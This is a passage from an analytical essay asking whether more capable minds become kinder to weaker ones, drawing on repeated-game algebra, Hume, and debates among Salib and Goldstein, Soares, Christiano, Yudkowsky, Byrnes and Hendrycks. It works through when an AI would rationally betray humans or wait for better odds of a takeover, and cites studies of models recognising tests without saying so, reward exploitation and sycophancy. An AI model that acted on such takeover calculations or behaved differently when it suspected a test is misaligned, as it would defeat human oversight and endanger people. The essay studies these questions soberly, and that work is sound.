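Let *T* be the payoff for betrayal, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual betrayal. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. It can stand for the chance that there will be another contract, or for how much less the firm cares about later money. Against a rival that uses the grim trigger, a firm that always cooperates earns

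*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

A firm that betrays now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ *T*(1 − δ) + δ*P*, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. As Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham put it in *Discounted Repeated Games*, each player needs to care about tomorrow at least half as much as today. If the payoff for betrayal were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 7/9.

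The foresight argument is partly right, because a firm that can't see past the next contract behaves as if δ were zero and will always undercut. But δ measures how much an agent cares about the future, not how well it can predict it. Hume listed strength of mind separately from sagacity for this reason. A brilliant machine whose only goal was to finish a task by five o'clock would have little reason to protect its relationships after five.

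Foresight can even destroy cooperation. Suppose both firms know that the tenth contract will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by bidding low on the tenth, so both will. But then cooperating on the ninth earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier contract. Two firms that looked less far ahead might have cooperated on most of the ten. *Repeated Games* avoids this problem by leaving the number of contracts open. Another textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, treats the failure of repetition to help as a serious puzzle, known as the Chainstore Paradox.

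When there is no known last round, patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to bid low forever, neither can gain by bidding high, however patient it is. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that endlessly repeated games have many equilibria, meaning patterns of play from which no player gains by departing alone. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that the theory rules out almost nothing an observer might see over any finite stretch of such a game. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether cleverer people or language models cooperate more.

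When the two builders cooperate, they benefit at the town's expense by keeping prices high. If they were more far-sighted, they would overcharge the town more reliably. Intelligent machines might likewise cooperate well with one another and treat us as the builders treat the town.

### When one builder can ruin the other

Now suppose that one firm is so much larger than its rival that it could bankrupt the rival with a single low bid. The larger firm would earn 5 on that contract and, with no rival left, 4 instead of 1 on every contract after that. The threshold becomes (5 − 3) / (5 − 4) = 2. Since δ can't exceed 1, no amount of patience will make the larger firm cooperate.

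The total value of each course of action, for different values of δ, is:

| δ | Cooperate for ever | Betray an equal | Betray and remove a weaker rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 401 |

Patience increases the advantage of cooperating with an equal, but it also increases the advantage of betraying a weaker rival, from 3 points when δ is 0.5 to 101 points when δ is 0.99. For example, a far-sighted firm has more reason than a short-sighted one to undercut a small rival, because it also values the later contracts it would win.

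Let *W* be what the stronger party earns in each round after the betrayal. The threshold is then (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *W*), which is below 1 only if *W* is less than *R*. Patience can therefore support cooperation only if the stronger party earns more per round by cooperating than it would after the betrayal. This can happen because the victim survives and retaliates, as in the original game, where *W* is 1, or because the stronger party needs something that only the victim can supply. If the larger firm depended on the smaller one's crane operators and earned only 2 a round without them, the threshold would be 2/3. If the victim can neither retaliate nor supply anything the stronger party needs, a more intelligent agent will just see more clearly that it earns more by betrayal.

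Hume had already described this situation, without algebra, in *Of Justice*. He imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us, because it exists only where everyone finds it useful. These creatures would keep their possessions only with our permission, and only our "compassion and kindness" would restrain us. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted them to see the Indians in the same way, and that they threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

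Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and says the missing condition is a rough equality of power. Many people would say that the weak creatures have a right to justice whether or not anyone finds it useful. They can reject Hume's account of justice and still accept his prediction about self-interest.

Hume also explains the widening circle of concern differently from Singer. In his account, rules of justice spread from the family to the whole society, and then to several societies, as people take a broader view and have more dealings with one another. If the rules spread because they are useful, we should expect them to stop spreading where they are no longer useful.

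### Would a stronger mind know that it was stronger?

Real conflicts are less predictable than the builders' game. An AI might not know, for example, whether its operators had a hidden way to switch it off. Suppose δ is 0.9, so that cooperation is worth 30 to the AI, a successful betrayal 41, and a failed betrayal 0. Betrayal then has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 30/41, or about 73%. An AI that put its chances at 60% would therefore cooperate.

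But uncertainty can cause fights too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 40% of the total to each side, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. They also point out that compromise gets harder when the sides can't estimate their chances. If each believed it had a 70% chance, fighting would seem to be worth 56% to each, and no split can give both that much.

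A far more capable party will probably also be better at judging its chances of winning a conflict, and it can wait for them to improve. A machine that gives itself a 60% chance today and expects 99% in a few years has a good reason to be helpful in the meantime. If we can see this coming, we have a reason to strike first, which gives the machine a reason not to wait. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AIs to improve themselves partly because humans who expected AIs to overtake them could not credibly promise to respect the AIs' other rights.

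### Who else is watching?

The larger builder might hesitate if other firms would refuse to work with it afterwards. If their refusal lowered its payoff by 2 a round, *W* would fall from 4 to 2 and cooperation could again be the better choice. Reputation works this way in villages, where people deal with the same neighbours for decades. Salib and Goldstein cite the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who argued that small, close-knit communities settle their disputes with hardly any help from the law. They doubt that reputation would be enough in a vast economy full of strangers.

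An AI that betrayed humanity would need to worry about its reputation only with whoever was left, presumably other AIs. Its reputation with them would matter only if they found out, had something it wanted, and took its treatment of us as a sign of how it would treat them. The last condition is doubtful. Lenders don't turn a man down for eating chicken, because how he treats chickens is little evidence of whether he'll repay a loan.

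However, the stronger side may not act together. Hume observes that men are strong enough to subjugate women if they unite, but that women can usually break up this alliance and share the men's privileges. Humans might similarly find allies among rival AIs. But Hume credits the women's success to their "insinuation, address, and charms", and it's unclear what we could offer an AI instead.

### Could a superintelligence need us?

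The obvious answer is trade. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they and humans could profit from ordinary deals. In their model, a successful attack brings a single prize of 5,000, while each deal brings each side 3. After 1,667 deals, trade has earned more than the attack would have. (Mutual attack is still an equilibrium as well, because nobody wants to be caught off guard by the other's first strike.)

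Salib and Goldstein say the numbers are only schematic, but the result depends on assuming extreme patience and a prize that comes only once. They ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if the discount factor δ is 0.999, an endless future of deals is worth only 3,000, so the attack is better. Trade is better only if δ is above 0.9994. If the captured factories and power stations also earned their new owner more than 3 a round, trade would never be the better choice.

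It is harder to see what a human could sell to a machine that does everything better. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at a job than you are if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would take computing power it could use to find primes.

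Cooperation could continue however intelligent the AI became, but it depends on what the AI is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to survive, so an AI short only of chips could keep us alive without giving any up. We do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let us starve.

Comparative advantage explains why Alice gains more from hiring Betty than from ignoring her. It doesn't show whether Alice would gain even more by taking Betty's office, because the law prevents that. Suppose a technician saves the AI 3 units of computing a day, but the land and electricity that support her could run robots that would save it 4. The AI would gain from trading with her, but it would gain more by replacing her.

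Salib and Goldstein agree that cooperation ends once an AI is powerful enough to defeat us easily or no longer faces any constraint that we could ease. They think that level of power is very high, partly because a more capable AI might remove its own shortages, for example by inventing fusion reactors. Trade is probably the best of these replies for machines of roughly human ability, which are Salib and Goldstein's main concern. It also gives us some hope with a superintelligence, but that hope depends on facts about robots and electricity that might change.

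### Is betrayal a kind of cancer?

A more ambitious reply is that complex systems naturally end up cooperating. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls cooperation a stable attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to settle into. The essay draws on the work of the biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells pursue shared goals. On this view, a cancer cell has lost its connection to the larger body and gone back to pursuing its own goals, and an AI that turns everything into paperclips would be the same kind of malfunction.

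The billions of cells in a body cooperate, but they carry almost the same genes, and a liver cell has no descendants that outlive the body, so it has little to gain from not cooperating. Even a tumour, whose cells have stopped cooperating with the rest of the body, usually dies with its patient. Humans and machines don't share their fate in this way. Cooperation among a wolf's cells also makes it good at killing deer, and predators and parasites have flourished for hundreds of millions of years without life becoming generally cooperative. Biology supports the claim that parts of a whole tend to cooperate when they survive or die together, but whether humans and a superintelligence would be parts of such a whole is still in dispute.

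The essay also argues from foresight that a mind able to model all the consequences of betrayal would see it destroying the system that keeps the mind itself running, so cooperation would be the "only rational" choice. This is right about an AI that needs people to run its power stations. But once its own robots could run them, the same modelling would show that it no longer needed us.

The essay answers that this argument assumes an AI whose goals were fixed separately from its knowledge, whereas language models absorb both from human writing. It limits its prediction to superintelligence descended from such models. Perhaps that superintelligence will inherit our concern for others, but then it would spare us because of what it values, whether or not cooperation benefits it.

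The author would reconsider if experiments showed that artificial agents betray each other more as they become more intelligent. This is a fair test if some of the games include a player who does not need the other, because the theory already allows clever equals to cooperate.

### The same bids, until the last one

Suppose the larger builder is kind, so that it counts each unit its rival earns as worth *k* units of its own. Cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*k* to it in each round, and ruining the rival is still worth 5 once and 4 afterwards. It will cooperate if

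*k* ≥ (2 − δ) / 3

When δ is 0.9, the firm needs to care only about 37% as much about its rival as about itself. Patience now helps the weaker party, because a far-sighted firm that cares also counts all the years its rival would lose. A firm that cares too little can still harm its rival if the prize is big enough, like the half-hearted agent that accepted the harm for 100 cubes.

As long as the two firms are equals and both are patient, this builder and a purely selfish one submit the same bids year after year. Generations of such dealings may have helped give humans a real fondness for reliable partners, but a mind that can calculate the payoffs doesn't need that fondness to cooperate. The town clerk who opens the envelopes can't tell the two builders apart until one has grown large enough to ruin its rival, when it may be too late to save the rival.

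## Where does human kindness come from, and would other minds acquire it?

Some builders would leave a small rival alone even if ruining it were profitable, because they like the woman who runs it. Calculating what they stand to gain doesn't produce that kind of fondness. If we knew where humans got it, we could ask whether an alien or a machine would acquire it too, and how much it depends on intelligence.

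The usual explanation for human kindness is evolutionary. Babies whose mothers loved them were more likely to survive and have babies of their own, so the genes behind such love spread. A mother whose baby is coughing wants the coughing to stop. She isn't secretly trying to spread her genes, and she may never have heard of them. As *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out, people regularly trade genetic success for other things they value, for example by using contraception or adopting. Kindness can therefore be a final goal even though the process that produced it rewarded only reproduction.

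### Five reasons to care about somebody

Care of offspring is probably the oldest source of kindness. A crocodile guards her nest and carries her hatchlings to the water in her mouth, and this doesn't take great intelligence. More intelligence may help a parent protect her young, but it isn't what makes her want to protect them.

Kin selection extends this to other relatives, who carry many of the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping tends to spread when

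*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the relative gains (both measured in surviving offspring), and *r* is how closely they are related. For full sisters *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that her sister can have three more will tend to spread, since 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. The same sacrifice for a cousin will not pay. No animal has to do this sum, and ants follow the rule quite well.

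Something similar happens among neighbours who aren't close family. A contributor to *The curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment* explains human niceness this way, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread gradually across the land, so an animal that cooperates tends to live near others that cooperate. Take the two builders' payoffs again, and suppose that a share *a* of an animal's encounters are with its own type while the rest are random. If *p* is the share of cooperators in the whole population, cooperators do better than cheats when

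2*a* > (1 − *a*)(1 + *p*)

If *a* is above one half, cooperators do better however many of them there are. This works for bacteria too. The contributor doubts that it applies to powerful AIs, which have little reason to treat their choices as linked to ours.

Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, requires some ability to remember individuals. Our ancestors could not keep perfect track of favours, and a warm feeling towards the man who shared his meat last winter served as a rough record of his help. If so, part of our kindness comes from the limits of our ancestors' intelligence.

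More dependable people have an advantage when others can choose their partners. If you can choose whom to hunt with, you will avoid someone who helps only when it benefits him, because you may one day break your leg and be unable to return the help. A person who really cares about others gets picked more often, provided that they can tell he does. Intelligence makes people better at both faking this concern and detecting when it is faked.

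Finally, human mothers get a lot of help from grandmothers, sisters and older children. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that this shared child-rearing made us unusually attentive to what other people feel, since babies had to win over helpers who weren't their mothers. Intelligence doesn't seem to be the cause here either, because marmosets share infant carrying and chimpanzees, which are much cleverer, mostly don't.

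| Source of caring | In an intelligent alien species | In a trained machine |
|---|---|---|
| Care of offspring | Likely if its young are few and helpless | None, unless developers imitate it |
| Kin selection | Likely | Would favour copies of the machine, not humans |
| Reciprocity | Likely among rough equals | Training can reward it, but a good calculator needs no fondness |
| Choice of partners | Likely if individuals can see through one another | Customers choose between AIs, but mostly see only behaviour |
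| Shared child-rearing | Possible, though only a minority of animals do it | None |

An intelligent alien thus has a fair chance of caring about somebody. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) similarly contrasts an alien from a social species, which might be loyal to its group, with an AI, which can be far less like us. But loyalty to one's group may not help outsiders. All five mechanisms explain concern for a child, a relative, a neighbour or a partner. A woman who stops her car for a hedgehog has extended that concern to a creature that will never repay her. Soares and Christiano disagree largely about how often other minds would extend their concern in this way.

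### The edible horse

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* replies to people who hope that an AI will become kind if it learns among others and its trainers reward it for playing nicely. People with this hope point out that ruthless people haven't taken over the human population, presumably because others notice them and refuse to deal with them.

Soares agrees that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but he thinks there were other ways to do that. An agent can build a long record of honesty, let others inspect its mind, or merge completely with an ally. A builder who publishes his accounts can win a customer's trust without caring about her, and it may be easier for machines than for humans to let others inspect their minds.

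Even a species that came to care about its allies might do so in a way we would hardly recognise as kindness. It might tolerate three mistakes but not a fourth, or be outraged by forms of cheating we would not notice. Power corrupts many humans, and Soares suggests that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind, one that nobody would think to guard against. Like Worley, he also suspects that empathy depends on the human way of using oneself as a model for other people.

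Finally, Soares expects that when a mind reflects on its own inconsistencies, small differences in how it resolves them will have large effects on what it ends up wanting. For example, an AI might be considerate only when there is a smiling person in front of its camera. If it noticed this inconsistency, it might start to care about people it can't see, or it might decide that the concern was a glitch and remove it.

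That seems right, but we can't infer from it which way the AI will go. In Soares's own human example, a man who enjoys sneering at people outside his group has a slight doubt about it, thinks it over and stops. Reflection can evidently magnify a small decent impulse. A mind that already cares about people for their own sake also has a reason to keep that concern, just as Gandhi had a reason to refuse the pill.

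Soares also makes the Copernican objection with an analogy. Someone who knew only about living things might expect every powerful vehicle to taste good when cooked, because horses do. Once she learned how engines work, she would see that being edible has nothing to do with pulling a cart. The analogy is more favourable to Soares than the real case, since we have built lorries and can check whether they are edible. But it explains well why he wants to know how kindness works before predicting where it will appear.

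### How little would be enough?

Christiano replied in comments on another post by Soares, about why concern for all kinds of minds doesn't arise automatically. He thinks a machine takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he disputes that the machines would care so little about us that they would kill everyone just to use our atoms.

Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weaker beings get what they want. Humans kill cows for beef, but he thinks we would not kill them for just any trivial gain, and that we would collectively spend well over a millionth of our resources on the weak creatures that happen to exist. He understands Soares and Yudkowsky to give a 90% chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, though this is his paraphrase and he admits that he may be unfair in lumping them together.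 He finds it odd to be so confident that machines will be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know. How much a single species should change our estimate depends on the prior, as the calculation with Beta distributions showed, but he thinks the arguments for a very low prior are weaker than the observation.

He adds that human wants are a jumble, and that the more unrelated wants a mind has, the more chances there are that one of them is kind. Competition would hardly remove such a small want. Suppose that one lineage of AIs spends a share *s* of its resources on others in every generation, while an otherwise identical rival spends nothing. After *n* generations the kind lineage will have shrunk, compared with its rival, to

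(1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *s* is 1%, it falls to about 1/23,000 of its rival's size after a thousand generations. If *s* is a trillionth, it loses only 0.1% after a billion generations. Hendrycks thinks billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime, but even then selection would barely act against so small a disadvantage. Because selection would be so weak, though, nothing would restore a trillionth of kindness if a random change removed it.

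The main question is how the accidents of human history combined to make people kind. Christiano reports that Yudkowsky lists about ten of these accidents, such as our need to trade favours, our inability to keep exact track of them, and our use of empathy to predict other people. As Christiano reconstructs the argument, this list implies that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machines have almost none. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because if ten separate things each made humans somewhat kinder, other species probably have some things that make them kinder too, though not the same ten.

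Suppose that each of ten accidents has a 10% chance of happening to a species, independently of the others. The species has about a 65% chance of developing some kindness if any one accident is enough, but only a one in ten billion chance if all ten are necessary. Soares's remarks about detail fit the hypothesis that all ten are necessary, while Christiano has in mind something closer to the hypothesis that any one is enough. For a tiny amount of kindness, Christiano's picture seems more plausible, but the accidents may not be independent in a machine. A machine has no kin, childhood or hunting partners, so it could miss most of the ten at once.

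Christiano replies that machines have their own sources of kindness. Developers train them in settings where kindness to people is a good strategy, and train them to imitate humans, who are known to be kind. He thinks his opponents' arguments might lower the chance of a little kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero.

Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans when they were not yet intelligent enough to do without kindness, and if it had kept selecting us as we became more intelligent, we might have stopped being kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He doubts that this matters unless kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that an AI would stop being kind if its training punished kindness for long enough.

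### A world without chickens

Soares's main reply is that "helping weaker beings get what they want" could mean almost anything. An AI might grant people wishes, and only the most careful people would survive their wishes. It is also unclear whether an AI looking after a baby would let the baby grow up. Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for.

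Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. If you try to help some creatures and they hate it, you try something else, and you don't need a perfect theory of their interests to know that they would rather not be murdered. Soares partly gave way, and the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals might keep humans around and change them to suit its preferences.

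Another participant gave a more troubling example. He loathes factory farming and would spend much of his own money to end it, but he would not mind a future without chickens, so his goodwill toward them isn't enough to keep the species going. Someone else asked why a machine with a trillionth part of kindness would not also take a trillionth part of pleasure in watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about us in ways that conflict with what we want. He was arguing only against complete indifference, and his argument seems stronger on that limited point.

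### Seventy-seven dollars from Bernard Arnault

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* disputes some people's expectation that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that doesn't care at all building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion fortune once held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that such a mind wouldn't spare the sunlight merely because the loss is small, just as Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

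As Yudkowsky later explained, the point is narrow. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. So the argument refutes the claim that a superintelligence would spare Earth just because the solar system is large, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who thinks the machine might have a slight desire to spare it.

A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice what falls on the Earth, so a mind that gave us that much could leave the hole. A trillionth would be too little for that by a factor of about 450. It would still be nearly 500 times the power needed to supply every human body with the 100 watts it runs on, before allowing for what is lost in turning light into food, but people might have to live somewhere less pleasant than under an open sky. Christiano similarly thinks that a billionth would be enough for humans not to have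 to die.

But a superintelligence that left surviving humans free might lose more than sunlight. Those humans might build a rival superintelligence, and the first one could then lose far more than a billionth of what it has. So very weak kindness protects us only while sparing us takes few resources and we pose no threat.

### What a machine picks up from human writing

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that it absorbs human values in the process. Authors usually write what their readers will find acceptable, so a model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong". On his view, the model learned facts and values from the same sentences, so it doesn't work out the facts first and then consult a separate list of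 values.

He also thinks that any intelligence needs values to determine what deserves its attention. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers, far too many to compare one by one. This is a good reason to think that a mind's values must guide its thinking throughout, but those values needn't be kind. A cube-maker could also save time by ignoring whatever had no bearing on cubes.

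The text is more mixed than the example suggests. It contains the nurse's advice, but also novels about con artists and transcripts of their trials. Predicting a con artist's next line requires working out what would reassure a frightened old man, which takes cognitive empathy but no kindness. Learning to predict text enables a model to write either the nurse's part or the con artist's, and most of us hope that later training will make it tend toward the nurse's.

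Heylighen attributes little inner life to the model. He says it has "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, and that its goals come from whoever is using it. He means this to reassure us that it has no desire to enslave anyone. But if the model's decency appears only when the context prompts it, it isn't yet kindness in the sense used here, and a different context might prompt something else.

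In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts much of the hopeful case. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He describes two ways an AI can manage to do something impressive. One is to imitate skilled humans. Byrnes thinks that language models owe nearly all their abilities to this, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. The other is to search for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome, which he calls consequentialism. Such a search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If the goal is to keep someone happy, the search may lead to drugging him.

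Byrnes thinks that only consequentialism can take a machine far beyond what humans already know. In his view, either language models will remain imitators and some other kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will change them until they search for whatever works. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans in that position invented writing, science and industry. For the models to do the same, something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that it would have to judge them by their results, and that what the models had learned from human text would matter less with each century.

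A commenter objected that humans also judge ideas by their results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. Perhaps a good enough imitator could copy the instincts along with the inventiveness. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but hasn't learned the general process by which Joe changes in between. This claim concerns the limits of the technology in early 2026 and could turn out to be wrong. Even then, the optimists might not be right, because Byrnes predicts ruthlessness on either path.

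The weaker part of Byrnes's argument is the step from searching for results to ruthlessness. The considerate agent who turned down 100 cubes was also searching for the best result, but it counted harm to others as part of that result. An agent becomes ruthless when its goal leaves out something we care about. Byrnes can reply that developers don't know how to write a goal that leaves nothing out, and that reward-trained systems have often exploited the gaps. Much therefore depends on timing. If imitation gives a model real concern for people before the model becomes a powerful planner, its planning may serve that concern. But if developers reward results heavily while the concern is still shallow, that training may remove it.

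### What does competition reward?

Heylighen and Hendrycks agree that natural selection mostly produces selfishness. Heylighen traces pecking orders, coups and poisoned emperors to this selfishness. He thinks AI does not share this history, because people select AI systems for being useful to them, which should make the systems the opposite of selfish.

However, usefulness isn't the same as kindness. Heylighen himself warns that selection for pleasing users makes AI sycophantic, and that chatbots have encouraged some people's paranoid or suicidal thoughts. The nurse was kind when she told the man that the expensive scan would not help him, whereas a system selected to satisfy customers might have booked it.

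Hendrycks expects the same process of selection to produce selfish machines, meaning machines that pursue their own ends with little regard for humans. He imagines companies giving their AIs goals such as designing next year's car, along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has every option that a law-abiding AI has, plus a few more, so it will tend to do better, and rivals will copy it. This can happen without anyone wanting a selfish machine. Building altruistic AIs doesn't help much either, since other developers can build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

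The two predictions differ mainly in how much they assume customers can see. While people check an AI's work and can tell honest help from the appearance of help, selection for usefulness should favour something close to honest help. As they check less, it favours whatever looks good in the short term. Laws and inspections can also change what is profitable, so selfishness isn't inevitable. But there is pressure towards power even when customers are satisfied. Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

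*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes the argument from competition furthest. It grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but doubts that a superintelligence would stay devoted to paperclips. Like Taylor's cube-maker, the superintelligence would have trouble deciding what still counted as a paperclip. It would also have to resist improving its own motives and defend itself against rivals that pursued intelligence directly. The paper expects those rivals to win, because means become ends over time and competition most favours greater intelligence as an end.

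A commenter points out that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author also admits that a machine with a silly goal might win once, early on, and then prevent any competition. Even if neither happens, the author says plainly that the argument doesn't imply any love for humans, and doesn't expect peaceful coexistence. The reasoning applies to kindness as well as to paperclips. A machine that cared about people would have to keep working out what counted as a person and what was good for one, which would slow it down in the race against machines that cared only about getting smarter. If competition really is that fierce, it would wear away any kindness that noticeably slowed a machine down.

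### Installing a mother

None of these pressures reliably produces kindness towards beings too weak to help or do harm. That makes Hinton's idea of building maternal instincts into AI more attractive, because it treats kindness as something to add. Maternal care is a good model because a mother looks after her baby even though it is far less intelligent than she is and can't threaten her or return her help. Byrnes likewise says that evolution specifically selected for social instincts in humans. He hopes that programmers will build something similar into machines, though he thinks that nobody yet knows how.

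Evolution produced caring behavior in a fairly crude way. A reed warbler feeds any chick that begs in her nest, even a cuckoo several times her size that has pushed out her eggs. Her instinct responds to signs of a hungry chick, and the cuckoo produces better signs than a warbler chick does. Developers could make the same mistake if they rewarded an AI for contented faces and grateful messages. A superintelligence would be much better than a cuckoo at producing such signs, and might find it easier to produce them without real people.

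Even if the developers avoid this and the machine truly loves us as a mother would, somebody has to decide whom it will favor, because mothers are partial to their own children. A machine devoted to one country's citizens could be terrible for everybody else. Mothers also take scissors away from toddlers, but they can usually expect the child to be ready to use them one day. A superintelligence might reasonably conclude that humans would never be ready to have back what it had taken from them.

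## What would count as evidence either way?

Suppose developers built something like maternal care into a machine, and each larger version looked after people better than the last. That would be very good news, but it would be weak evidence that intelligence brings kindness, because the developers would have put the kindness there, and larger models tend to get better at most of the things their developers train them to do.

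A result supports the general tendency claim only if we would not expect that result if the claim were false. If the claim is true, kindness should rise with capability in minds that arose independently, even where nobody rewarded it, and should extend to beings that can neither repay a favour nor punish a betrayal. Someone who denies the claim has no reason to expect this combination. A rise in one lineage could be luck, but if kindness were as likely to fall as to rise in each lineage, the chance of it rising in all of five independent lineages would be 1 in 32.

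If capability kept rising while kindness stayed flat or fell, that would count against the claim. So would evidence that kindness depends on training or upbringing instead. For example, a machine trained to nurse people might be kind while an equally intelligent one trained to sell things was not, and making either more intelligent might not change how kind it was. People who think the tendency appears only far above human level should say so before the results come in.

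### When kindness only seems to grow

Several things can make kindness seem to rise with capability when it does not, or when intelligence isn't the cause.

Teaching could explain why a bigger model behaves more kindly. If developers reward considerate answers, a bigger model will learn to give them more reliably, just as it would learn better French. Even without those rewards, a model has already been taught by the enormous amount of text it learned from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding favourable writing about AI to this text made models score better on tests of good behaviour, and that what models learned at this stage still influenced them after later training.

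Strategic cooperation can grow with intelligence too. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simple agents to play two games, rewarding each agent only for its own score. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the victim for a while, which leaves all the apples to the attacker. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

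With larger neural networks, the agents attacked more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks made the harder skill in each game easier to learn: hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. Someone who had tried only Wolfpack might have concluded that smarter agents care more about their partners, though none of these agents cared about anyone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, this was probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

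A model can also know the right answer without acting on it, just as the con artist could pass an ethics exam. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models that are now old. Their scores on a test of everyday moral knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.82, but good behaviour in text adventures where harming others can be rewarded correlated with it at −0.50. A researcher could therefore have supported either side by choosing which test to use. *MoReBench* (2025) found no significant correlation between how well 14 models reasoned about moral problems and which values they put first, though with so few models only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant.

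Asking a model how kind it is doesn't solve the problem. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared what 24 models said about their own altruism with their choices in short scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Most rated themselves as more altruistic than their choices suggested. The comparison is rough because the self-ratings used a seven-point scale, while the choices were scored by the percentage that were generous. The choices were also advice to a friend, so the models gave up nothing by being generous.

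### Who is watching?

Another possible source of error is that people may behave better when they know someone is studying them. In the dictator game, which seems to test kindness to the powerless, one player decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give something. But Decision Science News reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which Winking and Mizer gave people the same choice without telling them they were in a study, and nobody gave anything.

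*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* warns against making too much of one study of one population. In *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, Winking also found that it made little difference to donors whether recipients learned what they had decided. Perhaps knowing that one is in an experiment on generosity matters more than being seen by the person who benefits.

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at it. Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. The older version recognised tests 12.5% of the time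 and the newer one 45.5%, but the newer one mentioned the possibility unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

This could produce the pattern that the general tendency claim predicts. Suppose, with invented figures, that both versions help a stranger in 90% of the tests they recognise and 40% of those they don't. At the recognition rates above, the older version would help in about 46% of all tests and the newer one in about 63%. The newer version would look kinder, even though both help equally often when they think the situation is real.

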